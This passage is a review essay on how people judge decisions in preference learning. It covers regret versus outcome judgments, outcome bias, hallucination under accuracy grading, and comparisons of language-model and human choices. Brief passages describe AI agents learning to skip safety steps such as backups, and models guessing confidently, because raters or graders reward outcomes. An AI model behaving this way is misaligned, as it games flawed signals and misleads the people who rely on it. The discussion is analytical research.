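If people compare stretches of behaviour by decision regret, their comparisons are enough to identify the optimal policies. Regret can't fall below zero, and a stretch has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The stretches that nobody ranks below any other are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions, and an engineer can use them to find the best actions in every state. Any reward function that reproduces all the comparisons must rank the same stretches highest, so it must have the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

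Comparisons of partial return can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose the prize in the bet is 9 instead of 11. The bet now loses 0.5 on average, so the machine should play safe. But people who compare results without making mistakes still rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, as they did when the prize was 11. Their comparisons are the same for both prizes, so the machine can't learn from them whether to bet. People who compare decision regret would switch from favouring the bet to favouring playing safe.

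Mistakes can help here because people make fewer of them when the gap is large, so the error rate can be used to estimate the size of the prize. Two other problems remain even when people make mistakes. First, if the robot earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1, both two-step stretches gain 4 points and every comparison between them stays the same, but the robot will never go through the door because it earns points by walking. Second, when each stretch contains only one action, comparisons of partial return can't be used to infer the discount factor, which can change which action is best.

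This is a good reason to hope that people judge by decision regret, but it doesn't show that they do. Judging that way also requires them to recognise the best action when they see it. A beginner who watches a chess champion give up a queen may well think the other player's dull move is better.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

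They measured how well each assumption predicted comparisons they had held back. On their measure, where lower is better, guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and decision regret 0.57. These scores correspond to giving people's actual picks a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Decision regret did better, but neither assumption comes close to predicting what a person will pick. Among pairs with the same gap in reward, people tended to pick the drive that had done more to improve the van's position, which supports the idea that they look beyond the reward collected.

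The researchers then learned rewards from the comparisons and trained policies on them. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret assumption produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return assumption. With about 180 or more, both always produced one, though the regret version nearly always earned slightly more. Knox and colleagues had gathered some of the comparisons only to help the partial-return method, which otherwise did worse than driving at random.

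The van's moves had no random effects, so decision regret depended only on the reward collected and the change in value between start and end. The data therefore fit just as well with people judging results, as long as they count the van's final position as part of the result. Hatgis-Kessell, one of the researchers, later treated this way of judging as a separate standard, called change in expected return. In the betting example, it gives 10.5 to the winner, −10.5 to the loser and −0.5 to the machine that played safe. The van experiment is good evidence that people look ahead, but it can't show whether they make allowances for bad luck.

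### Why the usual assumption works anyway

Methods built on partial return have worked very well, which is puzzling if partial return describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people compare decision regret while engineers assume partial return, the engineers recover advantages and treat them as rewards.

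For the robot looking for the door, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If these numbers serve as rewards, the robot gets the best possible total, 0, by always stepping towards the door. In general, using advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also makes learning easier, because each step's score already reflects everything that follows, so the robot needn't plan ahead.

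The trouble comes from errors in the learned numbers. If they are slightly too high around some loop in the grid, the robot can circle it for ever, collecting points. If they are too low around every loop, it will finish the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons that followed decision regret exactly. In 1,080 training runs, treating the advantages as rewards changed the robot's performance in only 75, and in 73 of those, the numbers around the loops correctly predicted which method would do better. The mistake is usually harmless, but an engineer can't easily tell in advance when it won't be.

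To train systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, people compared single responses, and engineers trained the model to give the response with the highest learned score. The engineers ignored the later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The software is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage, but the justification differs. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns is hard to justify, because rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation. If it is an advantage, it already includes the later turns, so picking the response with the highest score is correct whatever the discount factor.

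When a student asks a chatbot for help with an equation, a full solution is more useful at once, but a hint may lead to a better lesson. A rater who picks the hint because of what the student will do next has already counted the rest of the conversation. An engineer who later adds up such scores over many turns could make the same kind of error as with the loops and reward the chatbot for dragging the lesson out or cutting it short.

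That reading makes sense of the method, but nobody has shown that it describes the people who rated the responses. Comparisons of single responses can hardly test it, because the standards differ mainly when applied to a series of actions.

### Training without a reward

If people compare decision regret, engineers can do without a reward function altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that pays the machine for keeping some randomness in its choices. In that version, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it:

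A(s, a) = α × log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is that probability and α sets how much weight randomness gets. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the formula for people's picks, which then contains only the policy. For example, with α at 1 and no discounting, the current policy might give a probability of 0.5 to each of the two actions in the stretch a person picked and 0.1 to each of the two in the other. The formula then gives the person's pick a probability of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01), or 96 per cent. Training adjusts the policy to raise this probability across all the comparisons, much as one trains a system to label photographs.

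On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier ones that used reinforcement learning, and it ran 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per stretch of behaviour, it beat them on five of the six tasks. Later work has built on it, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). But these results are about efficiency, and for the claim that people judge by regret, Hejna and colleagues rely on Knox and colleagues' earlier van experiment, which had 50 participants.

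Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, changed the definition of regret to suit unfinished reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a proof imagines how it will continue. They therefore compare the best achievable result with what the *actual writer* would probably achieve from that point, whereas Knox and colleagues assume that every later action is optimal. Under the new definition, a promising first line counts for less if its writer tends to go wrong later.

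Kim and colleagues trained small language models this way and compared them with models trained by five other methods. These included direct preference optimisation, a widely used way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a method based on prospect theory. On one chatbot benchmark, the larger of their models scored 55 per cent, against 33 for direct preference optimisation and 52 for the prospect-theory method. On another, the scores were 60, 45 and 64. Language models produced the training responses and judged these benchmarks, so the scores are little evidence of how people judge. And if methods based on regret and on prospect theory do about equally well, we can't infer from success in training which theory describes the raters.

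### Changing what raters look at

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, took the more practical approach of trying to make people fit a preference model's assumption, rather than looking for a more accurate one.

The researchers first showed some people a figure beside each drive in the delivery task. Of the 124 people whose data they kept, 39 saw the partial return, 43 saw the regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures, but both groups who saw one moved clearly towards judging by it. In practice engineers can't show such figures, because they don't yet know the reward, so the researchers also taught groups of ten people to calculate one figure or the other. This also worked, although the comparisons from people trained on partial return then produced poor policies.

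The training carried over less well to a new game with spaceships. People trained on partial return still used it, while people trained on regret were no closer to regret than an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had worn them out. Regret training also had less room to improve people's fit, because the untrained group was already fairly close to regret, closer than the group trained on partial return came to partial return.

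Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Nine people who answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved towards partial return. Nine who answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move significantly towards regret.

One version of the experiment added chance by letting the van enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. Entering was a good choice far from the destination and a bad one close to it, so a poor decision could now lead to a lucky result. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved people towards decision regret instead. Each group had only ten people, which is too few to settle how people treat luck. The results do suggest that raters have no single fixed standard for engineers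 to discover, since their judgments depend on both what they see and what they are asked.

### Paying for luck

Loewenfeld tested how people treat luck more directly, in an experiment at Toulouse that had nothing to do with machines. One participant, the agent, chose between two tickets on behalf of another, the principal, who received whatever the ticket paid. The principal then gave a €10 bonus either to that agent or to a randomly chosen one, so withholding it saved no money. One pair of tickets looked like this, with all three results equally likely:

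| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ticket | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 |
| Worse ticket | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 |

The better ticket's highest, middle and lowest prizes are each 45 cents more than the worse ticket's. Almost everyone should prefer the better ticket, and principals choosing between such tickets for themselves took it 94 per cent of the time. But the worse ticket pays more in two cases out of three.

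Sixty-eight principals decided on the bonus knowing only which ticket the agent had chosen. Across the main ticket pairs, they rewarded the better choice 86 per cent of the time and the worse choice 34 per cent. Another 73 principals also knew the result. For the pair above, they rewarded the better choice 90 per cent of the time after result 1, but only 24 per cent after result 3. They rewarded the worse choice 17 per cent of the time after result 1 and 83 per cent after result 2. Whatever the result, they were more likely to reward the choice of whichever ticket had paid more.

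An agent who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason to choose the worse ticket. Of the principals whose incentives clearly favoured one ticket in such cases, 71 per cent favoured the worse one, although they chose the better one for themselves. This problem disappeared when Loewenfeld rearranged the payoffs so that the better ticket usually won.

This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Loewenfeld models it with a weight w on the result. Counting each euro as worth the same, a principal gives the bonus if

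w × (chosen ticket's payoff − other ticket's payoff) + (1 − w) × (difference in average payoff) > 0

For an agent who chose the better ticket and got result 3, this is w × (−8.77) + (1 − w) × 0.45, which is negative once w exceeds about 5 per cent, so even a small weight on results reverses the incentive. Loewenfeld estimated the average weight at 59 per cent, but about two-thirds of principals seemed to judge by the result alone and most of the others by the choice alone.

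Decision regret can't explain these bonuses, because choosing the better ticket has zero decision regret whatever happens. The money received doesn't fully explain them either, since with that held constant, principals were 16 to 20 percentage points more likely to give the bonus if the chosen ticket had beaten the other one. They were comparing what they got with what they would have got from the rejected ticket, the same comparison that produces felt regret.

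Most agents expected the worse ticket to give them a better chance of a bonus, but most still chose the better one. Economics students and agents who did well on a test of careful thinking were more likely to choose the worse ticket for the bonus. A machine trained on such bonuses would have no scruples about doing the same. If its training ties each bonus to the choice of ticket, it will learn to choose the worse one, because a yes-or-no bonus depends on how often a ticket wins, not on how much it wins.

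Having nothing at stake may not stop paid raters from judging by results, even if principals were reacting to their own good or bad fortune. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) found that luck biased people's judgements of effort they had observed perfectly, and that handing the judgement to independent third parties did not solve the problem. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment, and principals blamed the agent for the lottery's result whichever option the agent had chosen. *Agency, Benevolence and Justice* (Mukherjee and Tracy, 2022) asked impartial spectators which gambles an agent ought to choose. The spectators largely agreed and agents tended to follow their view, but the principals' bonuses depended on the result.

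### How to find out which standard raters use

Loewenfeld's principals and the judges in the van experiment may not be very different. The van experiment involved no luck, while Loewenfeld's was almost all luck. People who look ahead when nothing is random, but reward good luck when something is, could have produced both sets of results.

To tell whether raters judge results or decisions, an experiment has to show them decisions whose odds they know, and vary the decision and the luck separately. In the betting example, raters would compare a machine that took the good bet and lost with one that played safe. Those who use decision regret should lean towards the machine that lost, while those who use partial return or change in expected return should strongly favour the one that played safe. The example of the robot and the door can then distinguish partial return from change in expected return,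 because both stretches collect the same reward but only one makes progress. A third test would keep the decision and its result the same but change what the other option would have paid. Only raters who compare results as Loewenfeld's principals did should change their minds.

The raters should also include people who do this work for a living, and they should judge the kind of long tasks that language models now carry out. Suppose one AI agent installs an update without a backup and nothing goes wrong, while another makes a backup first and then runs out of time. A rater who sees only the finished job will prefer the first. If many raters do, training will teach agents to skip the backup.

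In Loewenfeld's other group, principals who had to judge before they knew the result mostly rewarded the better choice. Engineers could partly remedy the problem by hiding the result from some raters and asking them about the decision, though this works only if raters can recognise a good decision without seeing its result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, so that a machine can learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it but that buying the ticket was a mistake.

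## How systems trained on accuracy or reward choose, compared with people

Where questions have known answers, engineers can score a system on accuracy without raters. Suppose a user asks a language model when a little-known chemist was born, and the model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing averages 0.3 and is the better choice. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so "I don't know" is the better choice, even though the guess is just as likely to be right as before. Scoring on accuracy alone treats a confident mistake as no worse than "I don't know", which few people who rely on the answer would accept.

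### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because any guess with some chance of being right scores more on average. They checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

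OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show their scores per 100 questions, calculated here under two marking schemes.

| | Doesn't answer | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
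| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but the other model scores better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4 per cent of the reward for a right one. Almost any user who minds being misled should therefore prefer the other model.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) if it answers, which is above zero only if p exceeds 0.75. They want the threshold stated in each question, because a question about a drug dose requires more caution than one in a pub quiz, and a model can't adapt to a penalty it hasn't been told about. Ideally the penalty would match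 the harm from a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

Students also guess when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers, as would any sensible test-taker, human or machine. Several national exams have used penalties to discourage guessing. A penalty adds another payoff, but the objective is still to maximise an expected score. Guessing is therefore a reason to distrust accuracy as an objective, but not by itself a reason to give up maximising outcomes.

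Grading doesn't explain every false answer either. A language model first learns by predicting text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays people ask for. They argue that grading is why later training doesn't remove these errors. That is plausible, but the two models in the table differ in much more than how their makers graded them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

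### Payoffs missing from the label

An omitted payoff is something the decision-maker cares about that the score doesn't record, such as the harm a wrong answer causes. In the best-known study of this problem, published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to train an algorithm to predict whether defendants would miss a court date, the only risk the law there allowed judges to consider in bail decisions. In their simulations, releasing people according to predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates.

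Judges who appear bad at prediction may be weighing harms that the algorithm's score leaves out. Suppose one defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court and would hurt nobody, while another has a 20 per cent chance of missing court and a 5 per cent chance of attacking someone. If only one can be detained, an algorithm scored on court attendance would detain the first, while a judge who worries about violence would detain the second, and this counts as an error under the algorithm's score.

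Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection by looking at other outcomes. Their simulated rule lowered every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Concern for these outcomes therefore doesn't explain why the judges did worse than the rule. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random.

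The checks work only for recorded information. If a judge released a man so that he could keep his job, the data may have no variable that shows the benefit of that decision. The same caution applies to most comparisons of human and machine choices, because they measure people against an objective that the researchers picked.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices between gambles. They also turned each choice into one between losses.

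| Gamble A | Gamble B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The benchmark was an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average. Each model's score was the correlation between its choices and the benchmark's across all versions of the questions, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

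The three models that work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) scored between 0.86 and 1. The four that the researchers class as conversational (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) all scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14. The conversational models also chose quite differently from people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

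The figure for people overstates how far they depart from maximising averages in daily life, because Ge and colleagues deliberately chose gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark. The first pair is one of Kahneman and Tversky's Allais problems at a twenty-fifth of the stakes, and the average payoffs of its two options differ by 0.36. A cautious person can also reasonably prefer a certain 3,500 to an 80 per cent chance of 5,000, though the benchmark counts this as a mistake. Someone who values money at its square root gets 59.2 from the certain sum and 0.8 × 70.7 = 56.6 from the gamble, so expected utility allows the choice.

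How the models learn the odds also affects their choices. In a second version, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The three leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately. The conversational models' choices moved sharply away from the benchmark and somewhat towards people's, while people's choices moved closer to the benchmark. The leading conversational models departed further from the benchmark with 20 payoffs than with 100. Part of this difference could be due to chance, since a prize with a 10 per cent probability appears twice in 20 draws on average but may well appear four times or never.

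Many researchers assume that machines calculate and people are emotional. Waldner and colleagues, for example, built this assumption into their simulated games. Ge and colleagues' evidence suggests that it is roughly right for a leading reasoning model given the odds in plain figures, but inaccurate for a chatbot that has to infer them.

### Fitting theories of choice to the models

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with four adjustable parameters. When the odds were stated, its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the choices of the three leading reasoning models, 0.55 to 0.87 with those of the conversational models, and 0.79 with people's.

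This doesn't mean that the reasoning models choose as prospect theory describes. When two of the four numbers equal 1, the formula reduces to average payoff plus randomness, so it fits anything that maximises average payoff. With so few gambles, very different settings can also produce the same choices. The best estimate of the curve of GPT-5.1's utility is 0.87, which suggests mild caution about gains, but the confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35 excludes that estimate and suggests a taste for risk. We can therefore learn very little about attitudes to risk from the individual numbers, as Ge and colleagues partly concede when they warn against reading them as precise.

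The regret model did much worse. With stated odds, its correlations ran from −0.26 for GPT-4.1 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its correlation for people was −0.24. But this is a poor test of regret theory, because the questions didn't specify which payoffs occur together. As written, the formula seems to assume that the two gambles' prizes always come up together. In the third pair it then compares 7 with 4, and nothing with nothing, so it must favour the 10 per cent chance of 7 however strong or weak the regret, even though the other gamble has the higher average. Loewenfeld and Zheng's tickets specify which payoffs occur together, so they would be a much better test for language models.

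### Similar earnings from different bargains

Average payoff is the right benchmark when researchers control what everyone wants. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled this with a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, and each player is privately told a value between $0.10 and $1 for each of the other colours. If blue is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can give the second a blue chip for a green one, gaining $0.30 while the second gains $0.40. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all, and keep whatever value they have gained.

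The researchers ran the game with 216 people, who received their gains in real money. They then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and purpose-built programs. These programs listed the values that the other players might place on their chips, removed any that those players' replies ruled out, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

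In the game with three colours, people captured 59 per cent of the greatest possible total gain and language models up to 62 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The purpose-built programs captured between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the number of colours.

The totals were similar, but the ways of bargaining differed. GPT-4o offered cautious trades that gave the other side a lot, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People offered trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. The purpose-built programs asked for a lot and often got nothing, which can happen when a program maximises its expected gain. An offer that would bring in $1 and has an even chance of acceptance is worth $0.50 on average, while a safer offer that would bring in $0.40 and is accepted nine times out of ten is worth only $0.36.

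Only the purpose-built programs explicitly maximised anything in the game, and they bargained hardest. GPT-4o's generosity could be a weakness against a tougher opponent, but the experiment didn't test this because each group played only against its own kind. Both language models date from May 2024, so their results are poor evidence of how current agents trade.

### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) examines choices that, unlike choices about money, can't be ranked by how much they earn. The chooser must decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney, knowing a few facts about each, such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers put questions from earlier studies of people to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

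Models and people agreed when one patient was better placed in every respect, but differed on how to weigh one consideration against another. People generally favoured the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models picked the younger patient regardless. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked the lighter drinker. When the patients differed only in how many people depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer dependants, unlike most people.

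The models' choices were also far more uniform than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

That comparison doesn't show that a model is more certain than an individual person would be, because the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, whereas the human figure comes from many different people. One person asked 60 times might vary their answers just as little. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single model again and again, so the model should reflect the range of views in the population. This is a reasonable demand to make of a public adviser, but it is a separate matter from how certain the model is.

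The better evidence comes from a version with a third option, to flip a coin. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) explains that it studied indecision because earlier research on such dilemmas had mostly asked people for strict preferences. In this version, people chose the coin flip in a good share of cases of every kind. The models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku was the least reluctant. Dickerson and colleagues then tried other wordings, such as "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose, but indecision stayed rare.

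A person who flips a coin may think the patients equally deserving, may find the considerations impossible to compare, or may not want to be responsible. The data don't distinguish between these reasons, but Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, leans towards the last. In an interview with Fetzer (2026) in *Who gets the kidney?*, he suggests that people "don't want to accept agency". If he is right, the models lack a motive that we might not want them to have. But if people flip coins because the values really are incomparable, using a model that always picks a patient hides a question that somebody ought to discuss.

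Nobody has shown that accuracy scoring caused the models' decisiveness here. Training that never gives credit for "I don't know" might well discourage coin flips, but these questions have no right answer to score.

Training on people's answers changed the models' behaviour quickly. Dickerson and colleagues took 30 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on them, and tested the models on 10 further decisions per person. When flipping a coin was an option, Qwen-3-14B's share of correct predictions rose from 45 to 66 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. Before training, none of the four models flipped coins. Afterwards they did so often, having learned roughly how much people hesitate but much less about when. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per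 cent of the cases in which the person had flipped.

### A model trained on ten million human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample to the idea that systems trained to raise a score must choose unlike people. It used more than ten million examples, compared with fewer than 4,000 in the kidney experiment. The researchers collected choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each session out in plain English. In one example, a person can take an 80 per cent chance of 4 points or a certain 3 points, and presses the key for the 3. The researchers then created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict which key people pressed. They added adjustable numbers amounting to 0.15 per cent of the original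 model, and training took about five days on a single processor.

Centaur's training objective contains nothing about loss, regret or stories. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the key the person pressed, which is not quite the same as scoring it on accuracy. Suppose 70 per cent of people take the certain 3 points. A model scored on accuracy should always predict the certain option, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Predicting each option as often as people choose it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. Under Centaur's objective, the average penalty is 0.61 if the model gives the certain option a probability of 70 per cent, and 1.39 if it gives it 99 per cent. Centaur's objective therefore favours a model that reproduces the disagreement between people, whereas accuracy favours one that always predicts the majority choice.

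The table shows the average penalty in four tests, where lower is better. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment, and one of them is based on prospect theory.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
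| Three options, where training had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed the specialised model in every experiment but one. It also improved on unfamiliar tasks, so it is unlikely to be just a memorised list of answers.

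Most of these predictions were easier because Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices in the same session. Somebody who has pressed C nine times will probably press C again, and a model can predict that without any understanding of the task. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play three kinds of game by itself, with its own choices fed back in. In a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In a learning task, it planned ahead in some runs, repeated previously rewarded choices in some, and mixed the two in others, as people do.

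In another test, Centaur had to predict how other players would behave in economic games. It predicted people's behaviour correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for artificial players with matching statistics. The people in the original experiment also found the artificial players harder to predict.

### Whether predicting people means capturing how they decide

Binz and colleagues use the word "capture" in their title, but it is disputed whether prediction is enough to justify it. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Schröder and colleagues, who found that small changes in wording can substantially alter a model's answers, even when the model was trained to mimic human judgements. People also respond to wording, so this sensitivity alone is weak evidence against the model. The objection becomes serious if the model changes its answer where people wouldn't, because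 it has then learned something about the phrasing of the experiments instead of the people in them.

The other main complaint is that nobody can derive a theory from 70 billion parameters. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies Centaur to how programmers understand code, says that researchers give up some interpretability in exchange for predictions that should be better and more general.

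Binz and colleagues have a partly convincing reply, because they used Centaur to find a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The explanation DeepSeek-R1 generated for their choices was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy missed a predictable pattern in the choices. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules (counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert), and the score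 fell to 71.7. The new model predicts as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

The method is called scientific regret minimisation because it is used to find where a theory falls furthest short of the best available predictor. The name does not refer to regret felt by the participants.

The example suggests a modest use for Centaur, as a measure of how much of people's behaviour a theory has yet to explain. It doesn't show that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices, and in some cases better prediction couldn't settle whether it does, even in principle. Herweg and Müller proved that someone who dreads large regrets and someone whose attention goes to striking payoffs can make exactly the same choices, so even perfect predictions of those choices wouldn't show whether regret or attention produced them.

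Centaur's training data also have gaps. Its developers acknowledge that the data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich participants, contain little about individual differences, and leave out experiments that can't be put into words. Nearly all the experiments are short laboratory tasks. Success with slot machines is weak evidence about decisions such as founding a company or turning down an offer for one, which involve the kind of uncertainty that narrative theorists care about.

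### Separating the objective from the data and the prompt

Centaur and a reasoning model can both start from a network trained to predict text, and both are trained to maximise a score, but their choices depend heavily on whose answers earned that score. When the options are a certain 3 points and a gamble that averages 3.2, Centaur learns to predict that people will take the certain 3, whereas the reasoning model would probably take the gamble.

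Some of the open models in Ge and colleagues' study come in pairs built on the same base. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics chose much more like the average-maximising benchmark than the version trained for conversation. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with copies saved after each stage of training. Engineers first trained it to imitate example answers, then on comparisons between answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check. When the odds were stated, the reasoning version already chose almost perfectly consistently after the first stage, and Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later two. The rewards therefore probably did not turn it into a maximiser, and the researchers suggest that the example answers made the difference.

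This is good evidence against the simple story that reward training produces cold calculation, but it has limits. When the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version received past payoffs instead of stated odds, the fitted measure of its consistency rose from about 22 after the first training stage to the maximum of 1,000 after the second, so later training may matter for harder versions of the task. Example answers for reasoning models also often come from other models that engineers had trained with rewards, so the objective may already have had its effect through those earlier models.

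The prompt is a third influence on a model's choices. Conversational models often changed their choice when the order of two gambles was swapped or the same amounts were described as losses. Both changes affected people less, so framing effects are not unique to humans. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back, perhaps because models without training in mathematics write more without reasoning better.

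A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on one set of gambles, varying the choices they learn from and the training objective separately. Some copies would learn from people's choices and others from the choices with the higher average payoff. Within each group, some would be trained for accuracy and others on Centaur's kind of score. By the arithmetic above, among the copies that learn from people's choices, those trained for accuracy should learn only the majority's answer, while those trained on Centaur's kind of score should keep the minority's as well. Researchers could then ask every question in several wordings and orders to check that the results come from the training and not the prompt.

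## Whether regret can and should be part of a machine's objective

A model trained on people's choices, such as Centaur, may pick up any aversion to regret those people have, even if its objective does not include regret. A designer who wants to include regret in the objective must decide what to score. The usual approach is to count regret as part of the outcome, so that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a different and worse outcome than simply getting nothing.

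### Putting regret into the outcome

Counting regret as part of an outcome can make the usual choices in Allais's problem consistent with maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that people often defend these choices by saying that a chance of a higher prize doesn't justify the risk of ending up with nothing when they could have had the money for sure. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.5. In the first choice, the gamble scores 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.04, which beats the sure million. If "nothing, having turned down a sure million" has a utility of −5, the gamble scores only 0.99 and the person should take the million. In the second choice, neither option is certain, so "nothing" is still worth 0, and a 10% chance of $5 million beats an 11% chance of $1 million by 0.15 to 0.11.

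Bell made the idea more systematic by treating regret as an extra attribute of an outcome, much as a job has both a salary and a commute. Each outcome then pairs what the person got with what they would have got otherwise. An analyst can ask how much money the person would give up to avoid a particular regret. For someone who would give up nothing, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

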